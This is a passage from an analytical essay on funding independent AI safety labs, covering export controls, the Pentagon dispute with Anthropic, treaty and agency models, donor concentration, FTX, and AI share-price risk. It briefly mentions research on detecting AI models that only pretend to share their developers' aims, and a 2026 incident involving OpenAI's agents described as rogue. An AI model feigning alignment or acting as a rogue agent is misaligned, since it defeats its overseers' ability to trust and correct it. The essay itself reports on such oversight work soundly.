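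The department lifted the controls on 30 June after reviewing the security concerns with Anthropic's cooperation, as Miller (2026) reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Access began to return the next day. But Zafar (2026) reported in *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* that the company still had not learned why the government had acted. Both accounts could be true, because an official's remarks to a journalist are not a formal explanation. The controls came three months after the Pentagon's designation, but the timing alone does not show that they were another punishment.

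A government should be able to stop the release of a model with a dangerous flaw. But if it does not explain what the developer must fix, labs may become less willing to report flaws. Export controls can also interrupt safety research. Under American rules, sharing controlled technology with a foreign national inside the United States can count as an export, so a lab might need licences for some of its own staff. Foreign testers, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, could lose access too.

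### Whether revenue helped Anthropic resist

Both cases involved a company that earned nearly all its money outside government, so a lab that refused public funding would still be subject to government control. But Anthropic's other income made it easier to refuse the Pentagon. Even at its $200 million ceiling, the two-year agreement would have supplied only about 0.2 per cent of the company's revenue in the first nine months of 2026.

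The government could also pressure Anthropic by threatening its commercial revenue. More than a hundred business customers told the company they were worried about the designation, and one partner switched to a rival's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic told the court that the full measures could cost it "multiple billions of dollars" in 2026. Even $2 billion would be more than 25 times what the Pentagon agreement could have paid in nine months.

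Lin suspended most of the measures on 26 March, less than a month after they began, so it is impossible to know whether Anthropic could have held out without the courts. Its revenue gave it no obvious way to resist the export controls, which restricted the products it sold.

Public funding would give the government a simpler way to apply pressure. Notice & Comment, a blog about administrative law, noted that the Pentagon could have ended its relationship with Anthropic through ordinary procurement. Lin also stressed that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier. Losing the contract that way would hardly have affected Anthropic, but a lab with no other income would have to close. The government could force that closure without invoking national security or breaking any law.

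A publicly funded lab that went to court would also have to pay its bills while it waited for a ruling. The table shows the reserve it would need to cover nine months of computing, roughly the time since the government acted against Anthropic in February. The table is based on research computing costs of $24 billion a year for a leading lab and $2 billion for a follower.

| Share of computing costs paid by the government that withdraws | Reserve for a leading lab | Reserve for a follower |
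|---|---|---|
| All | $18 billion | $1.5 billion |
| Half | $9 billion | $750 million |
| One fifth | $3.6 billion | $300 million |

In 2025, Columbia and Harvard had to choose between meeting the US government's demands and losing federal funding. The government cancelled about $400 million of Columbia's grants and contracts, and in July Columbia agreed to pay $221 million to settle and regain most of its funding. Harvard rejected the demands and lost access to $2.2 billion in grants, but in September a court ruled that the government had acted unlawfully. Harvard's endowment was about 75 times its yearly federal research funding, compared with about 11 times at Columbia. Two universities are too few to prove that reserves made the difference, but Harvard could certainly afford to resist for longer.

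### Whether a state project would concentrate power

The Pentagon dispute is also relevant to who should control the most capable models. In a January 2026 essay, Dario Amodei warned of "AI-enabled totalitarianism" and argued that democracies need firm limits on their own use of AI. A government normally needs soldiers, police and officials to carry out its orders, and they can refuse. If it controlled the only frontier lab and trained the lab's models to obey, it could do more without those people's consent.

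Having several separate labs offers some protection because one of them can refuse a government use it objects to. But when Anthropic refused, Hegseth said that the Pentagon had many other suppliers, and OpenAI announced its own agreement within hours of the break. Competition let Anthropic survive without the Pentagon, but it also made Anthropic replaceable. A lab that refuses can keep to its own principles, but the use it objects to can still go ahead unless its rivals also refuse or the law forbids it.

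Hegseth replied to Anthropic that the president and the American people should decide the future of their armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". He had a point about accountability. Voters can replace a president, but neither they nor ordinary shareholders can remove Anthropic's founders, and even OpenAI's board failed to remove Altman in 2023.

Elections are a weak check on a project as secret as the Manhattan Project, and they come years apart, while the abilities of AI models change within months. In Anthropic's case, the more immediate check on elected officials was a judge, responding to a lawsuit the company could afford to bring. A single state lab would have no reason to sue its own government, so outsiders would need both the information and the legal right to challenge the government.

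### Safeguards

A treaty can prevent any one government from controlling some decisions. CERN's founding convention says that the organization "shall have no concern with work for military requirements" and must make its results public. The same terms would protect an AI lab from demands like the Pentagon's and prevent most secrecy. Governments gave up little by accepting these terms for particle physics, which has few military uses, but they would be much more reluctant to accept them for AI. A lab with dangerous models also should not have to publish everything.

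CERN's council also limits the power of its largest funders. Each member state has one vote, including Germany, which contributes the most, about a fifth of the total. The members jointly choose the director-general, normally for five years. The laboratory kept operating after Spain left in 1969, and Spain rejoined in 1983.

A council of governments protects a lab from the politics of a single member better than from political decisions its members agree on. After Russia invaded Ukraine, CERN's council voted to end the lab's cooperation with Russia, and several hundred scientists at Russian institutions lost their access in November 2024.

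A project may also be harder to cancel when several countries pay for it. In June 1993, the House voted 216 to 215 against cancelling the International Space Station's predecessor, a few months before it rejected the Super Collider. The station had partners in Europe, Japan and Canada, while the collider had attracted little foreign money. But the two projects differed in many other ways, and the station survived by only one vote, so foreign partners may not offer much protection.

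Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is an independent national body that already funds AI safety research. Parliament created it in 2022, with an initial budget of £800 million, to support ambitious research without ministers choosing the projects. One £59 million programme works on mathematical guarantees that AI systems will behave safely. The law prevents ministers from dissolving the agency for ten years.

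Ministers still appoint ARIA's chair and set its budget, and they can give it binding instructions on national security grounds. A frontier lab would probably receive such instructions far more often than an agency that funds research. ARIA is also young, and no government has yet tested its independence in a serious dispute. Its structure would help most against ministers meddling in ordinary research decisions.

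Multi-year budgets protect a lab from sudden cuts, though not completely. The European Union set aside about €95.5 billion for its Horizon Europe research programme from 2021 to 2027, then cut €2.1 billion, about 2 per cent, in 2024 to help pay for other priorities, including aid to Ukraine. The US Congress can also provide several years' money at once, but a later Congress can take back whatever an agency has not yet committed. A government that wanted a lab to be independent could pay a few years' funding into a reserve controlled by the lab's trustees. Covering two years of computing for a follower lab would take $4 billion if its computing costs stayed flat.

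Such a reserve would protect a lab from its funders but not from export controls. Even a lab in Geneva or Montreal, with a treaty, an independent board and funding from ten governments, would probably depend on American-designed chips, and the US government could block their sale to it.

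## How dependence on donors and AI share prices would affect a lab

A lab without customers would need its donors to keep giving, although donors can't classify its research or block its exports as a government can. A donor can stop giving or attach conditions to the next grant. Even a donor who wants to keep giving may become unable to, because most large fortunes consist of shares whose value can collapse. A donor who owns shares in AI companies may also gain or lose money because of what a safety lab publishes.

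### Donors who leave or set terms

When Musk suspended his donations in 2017, OpenAI had less than three months' cash. The harm from losing a donor depends on the donor's share of the budget and on the lab's savings. A lab with six months' spending in reserve could fill the gap for two and a half years if it lost a donor who supplied a fifth of its budget, but for only seven and a half months if the donor supplied four fifths.

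Benjamin Todd, who co-founded the careers charity 80,000 Hours, estimated in January 2025 that Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, supplied more than half of all philanthropic money for AI safety. It gave through Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving later that year. Many organisations in the field got about 80 per cent of their budgets from Good Ventures.

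Good Ventures had recently stopped funding several kinds of work, including research on whether AI systems could be conscious. It also stopped supporting groups linked to the rationalist community, an online movement that worried about AI early on. These groups included the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest AI safety organisations. A donor may have good reasons for such choices, but a grantee can do everything it promised and still lose most of its income.

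In October 2025, Coefficient acknowledged that it held "a concentrated share of AI safety philanthropic funding" and asked other donors to correct its blind spots, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* Coefficient is the main funder of Transformer, a publication about AI.

A dominant donor can influence a lab without giving instructions. If the lab's leaders know which projects the donor likes, they may drop the others before asking for money. Outsiders would find this hard to detect, because a lab doesn't publish the project ideas it drops.

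### When the donor's fortune disappears

The FTX Future Fund opened in February 2022 with money from Sam Bankman-Fried and other executives of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange. It planned to give away at least $100 million that year, and possibly up to $1 billion, with AI safety among its priorities. By September it had committed about $160 million. FTX collapsed in November, and the fund's staff resigned, warning that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its grants. A jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of defrauding FTX's customers.

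Some recipients of FTX donations had to return them. American bankruptcy law generally lets the managers of a failed company reclaim gifts it made while insolvent in the two years before it filed for bankruptcy, because it received nothing of equal value in return. Effective Ventures, a group of charities, agreed to repay $26.8 million, everything it had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. A lab would still owe the money even if it had already spent such a gift on chips.

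Jeff Kaufman, who works at the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, told Transformer that gifts of Anthropic shares don't carry this risk. He argued that even if the whole AI industry failed, nobody would reclaim donations made by employees who had earned their shares honestly. This differs from FTX, but it protects only gifts a lab has already received, and pledges could still shrink to almost nothing.

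The FTX case also shows that a second large donor may provide little protection. Facebook's parent company, Meta, lost about 64 per cent of its market value in 2022, which greatly reduced Moskovitz's fortune. Open Philanthropy, which he funds, paused most new commitments in its long-term programmes, including AI safety, in the same month that FTX failed. The two fortunes came from different industries, cryptocurrency and social media, but investors turned against both that year.

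### Money that follows AI share prices

The roughly $430 billion of AI-linked charitable wealth is almost entirely shares in two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic. Two longtime donors, Moskovitz and LawZero backer Jaan Tallinn, were also among Anthropic's first investors in 2021.

Anthropic's board could next add shares to the Public Benefit Fund at a price of about $124.50, according to a TechCrunch report that Canelakes cites. The addition would be worth about $42 billion at that price. If the price falls instead, the fund gets no new shares and its existing shares lose value.

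Suppose a donor sets aside $100 billion in AI shares to pay a leading lab's research computing bill of $24 billion a year, and sells some whenever a payment is due. If the share price and the bill stayed constant and the shares paid no dividends, they would last a little over four years. If the share price halved at the start, they would last about two.

| What happens | How long $100 billion of shares lasts |
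|---|---|
| Shares and computing keep their prices | 4.2 years |
| Shares halve at the start | 2.1 years |
| Shares halve after one year | 2.6 years |
| Shares halve at the start and computing becomes 20% cheaper | 2.6 years |
| Shares and computing both halve at the start, but 70% of the bill is under fixed-price contracts | 2.5 years |
| Shares and the whole computing bill halve at the start | 4.2 years |

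The last row describes the best case for a donor with AI shares. A slump might reduce demand for chips, so the lab could buy the same computing for less. But the savings would fully offset the fall in the shares only if the lab's computing bill fell by the same percentage. A lab with long contracts would save little. A lab that rents everything by the month would pay less in a slump, but it would pay more in a boom and might find no chips available.

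When AI shares fell in late 2026, lower chip prices probably did not offset donors' losses. Bomey (2026), in *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff*, reported that Nvidia's shares lost 47.5 per cent of their value between 6 October and 20 November. Yet the company reported runaway demand for its chips and raised its revenue forecast for 2027. A supplier with that much demand has little reason to cut prices. A donor with all its money in Nvidia would have lost nearly half of it, while the lab's bill probably stayed about the same.

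This episode was short, and part of Nvidia's fall followed a scandal involving its chief executive. In a slump lasting years, lenders might stop financing data centres, and companies with too much equipment might rent it out cheaply. The leading labs would also have less money to spend, so a lab trying to keep up with them could spend less too. But this would take time, because Anthropic alone has about $682 billion of firm commitments for computing and infrastructure, which it must pay regardless of its share price.

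Anthropic's shares have risen and fallen sharply since it listed. They began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November, after an initial sale at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026). They reached $115.10 that day and closed at $88.91 the next. They were still closing below $83 on 25 November, according to MarketWatch's *Anthropic is getting fast-tracked into the Nasdaq-100* (2026), but climbed to $121.04 by 3 December, nearly 50 per cent above their lowest close. TMTPost's *Anthropic股价连续7个交易日上涨，盘中创上市新高* reports that they touched $124.17 in early trading on 4 December. That was 33 cents below the price at which the Public Benefit Fund could grow.

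The founders, the fund, and the employees with their matching shares account for about 3 billion Anthropic shares. Every $1 change in the share price changes the value of this charitable wealth by about $3 billion, more than a follower lab's computing would cost in a year. The wealth fell by about $100 billion between the first day's high and the lowest close, and had regained all of that by 3 December.

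A donor who could wait for the share price to recover would have lost nothing. But a leading lab needs about $2 billion a month for research computing. To raise that sum at the lowest closing price, about $81, a donor would have had to sell nearly 25 million shares, compared with fewer than 17 million on 3 December. Although the price recovered within days, the donor would have permanently lost the extra shares.

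### Grantees that examine their donors' companies

Share ownership also gives donors a financial interest in what a lab finds. The OpenAI Foundation owns 26 per cent of OpenAI and can appoint its board (Olson, 2026, *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*). If the foundation funded a safety lab whose findings lowered OpenAI's value by 1 per cent, the foundation would lose about $1.7 billion, close to the upper estimate of a follower's yearly computing bill.

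Other findings could benefit a lab's donors. If a lab funded by Anthropic's shareholders showed that a rival's models were dangerous, some of the rival's customers might move to Anthropic. Even if the lab were right, readers would have reason to ask whether it had examined Claude as closely.

Personal greed is probably a smaller danger than these sums suggest, because if Anthropic's founders keep their pledge, most of any loss would fall on the causes they support. But a founder might still resist findings that would shrink their donations, or doubt the findings out of loyalty to the company.

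Redwood Research has a milder version of this problem. A $36 million grant from Coefficient pays for its work on controlling AI systems and detecting models that only pretend to share their developers' aims, according to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*. Redwood helped OpenAI investigate the July 2026 incident involving OpenAI's agents, and Redwood's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, spent six days at OpenAI's offices with two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

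Most of Coefficient's money has come from Moskovitz's Facebook fortune, so Redwood was not investigating a company that had made its main donor rich. Its donor does have ties to Anthropic, one of OpenAI's rivals. Moskovitz was an early investor, and Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, now works there and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. These ties don't show that Redwood treated OpenAI unfairly. METR's participation also helped, because METR accepts no money from AI companies or their executives.

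Coefficient's Alexander Berger defended this kind of funding in his interview with Smith. He said that infrastructure like Redwood "clearly would not exist without philanthropic support". He argued that governments move more slowly and that "you don't necessarily want" companies to regulate themselves. Berger also denied that Coefficient was the "Anthropic Foundation" and said it did not have the same personal stake in the companies' disputes as others.

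His argument about speed is persuasive, since OpenAI needed outside experts within weeks and Redwood already had them. But the conflict of interest remains and could grow. Smith expects Coefficient to be one of the two main channels for the new AI wealth, so more of its money may soon come from people who own Anthropic shares.

Critics expect donors to favour research that suits the companies their money came from. Holly Elmore runs PauseAI US, a group that wants to halt frontier development. She has accused Coefficient of refusing to fund her organisation "because they serve Anthropic's interests". A commenter on a forum for effective altruists, who try to do the most good per dollar, predicted that donors from the industry would be slow to "bite the hand that feeds them".

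This could happen without donors conspiring. Most people who joined Anthropic believe that building frontier models can make AI safer. They may sincerely prefer to fund better tests and training methods, which companies can adopt while continuing to build. If a lab concluded that frontier development should stop, it would be asking those donors to fund work that conflicts with both their career choices and their interests as shareholders.

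This is still mostly a prediction, because many Anthropic employees cannot yet sell or give away most of their shares. Coefficient's refusal to fund PauseAI US could also reflect an honest judgement that the group's campaigns don't work. Leif Wenar, a Stanford philosopher and harsh critic of effective altruism, told Transformer that paying people to hold you accountable is inherently risky. He also said he would be very enthusiastic if Anthropic's employees used their money to improve their own industry, which they understand better than anyone.

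TNW links the conflict of interest to share prices, arguing that if AI shares fall, the budget for checking AI companies will shrink just when the checks matter more. Checks could plausibly matter more in a slump, because a company short of money has more reason to rush a release. But a slump could also leave companies unable to train the most dangerous models, so there would be less to check.

### What the remedies cost

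Selling shares early protects a donor from a fall in their price, but the donor misses any later rise. The managers of FTX's bankruptcy sold its stake in Anthropic, about 8 per cent of the company, for about $1.3 billion in 2024. If they had kept the stake and later share issues had halved that percentage, it would have been worth about $60 billion at Anthropic's $1.5 trillion valuation in November 2026. They were right to sell, because they owed money to FTX's customers, but few donors would find it easy to give up such a gain. A donor could sell enough shares to cover a few years of the lab's bills and keep the rest.

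When the lockup on Anthropic's shares ends, donors who hold them will compete with other insiders for buyers. Anthropic is due to join the Nasdaq-100 share index on 21 December, and funds that copy the index will have to buy its shares, which could raise the price for a while. But SpaceX's shares fell by nearly 7 per cent on the day it joined the index in July, according to The Queenslander's *Anthropic nabs Nasdaq 100 spot after wild post-IPO ride* (2026).

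Having many donors protects a lab better against donors changing their minds than against a fall in the market. Suppose ten donors each supply a tenth of the budget, and each has a 10 per cent chance of leaving in a given year. If they decide independently, the chance of losing at least half the budget is about 1 in 600, compared with a 1 in 10 chance of losing all of it with a sole donor. But there is a 65 per cent chance that at least one of the ten will leave, so in most years the lab would have to look for a replacement. And if all ten have their wealth in Anthropic shares, one bad month could force them all to cut back together. Donors with money in land, bonds or other industries would help the lab more than several more donors with money in AI companies.

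Another way to protect a lab's independence is to refuse donors with conflicts of interest. METR also turns down money from people it works with directly on major decisions about risk, and says it has usually been even stricter than that. An evaluator's budget is small enough to allow this. A lab that needed $24 billion a year could hardly exclude the people who hold most of the new money, though a follower lab might manage it with one or two very rich donors from other industries.

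An irrevocable trust would let a lab publish findings that angered its donor without losing its income. The donor transfers assets to trustees, who must use them for the lab, and the donor cannot take them back. But the donor would also be unable to stop the funding if the lab became reckless, so the trustees would need the power to stop it, which makes the choice of trustees very important. A trust that kept its AI shares would still have an interest in their price, so it would have to sell them to protect the lab's judgement as well as its budget.

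A spending reserve would help a lab through a dispute with a government, and would also give it time to replace a donor who leaves or loses their fortune. If a follower's annual costs started at $2 billion and rose by 70 per cent a year, a $4 billion reserve would last about 19 months instead of two years. The lab would have to keep the reserve in cash or safe bonds, and couldn't spend it on chips in the meantime. A donor who cares about what the lab achieves in the next three years may not think the reserve is worth that delay.

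Keeping donors off the board costs less money but may deter some of them. In 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended a $30 million grant to OpenAI, and Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board as part of the deal. A seat lets a donor check how the lab spends the grant and object to risky decisions. Without one, the donor would have to rely on published accounts and independent reviewers. The lab's directors could then vote without the donor present, though they would still know that the donor decides on the next grant.

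### Donors compared with investors

Investors can't ask a company for their money back just because its shares have fallen. Anthropic received about $91.6 billion before fees from its public share sale, including the extra shares its underwriters bought. Seven companies, including Nvidia, Google and Microsoft, bought another $26.0 billion of shares privately. Days later, the share price fell below $83, but Anthropic kept all the money and the buyers bore the loss.

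A donor who pays year by year can have more power over a lab than an investor who has put in far more money. Anthropic's founders can outvote its shareholders on most matters, but no voting arrangement can make a donor renew a grant. Investors regain some power when a company needs another round of funding, but they usually all want a higher return. Donors' wishes are harder to predict, since one may want open publication, another may want secrecy, and either may lose interest.

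Low share prices would hurt a commercial lab too, because it would raise less money from each share it sold. But its customers pay for the work its models do, and a brief fall in share prices gives them no reason to cancel. A lab funded by gifts of AI shares would have no such income.

A donor could give a lab funding almost as secure as equity, without the demand for profit, by paying the whole sum upfront and giving up the right to reclaim it. Funding ten years of computing this way for a lab that trails the frontier, at $2 billion a year, would require about $20 billion in cash before the donor saw any results.
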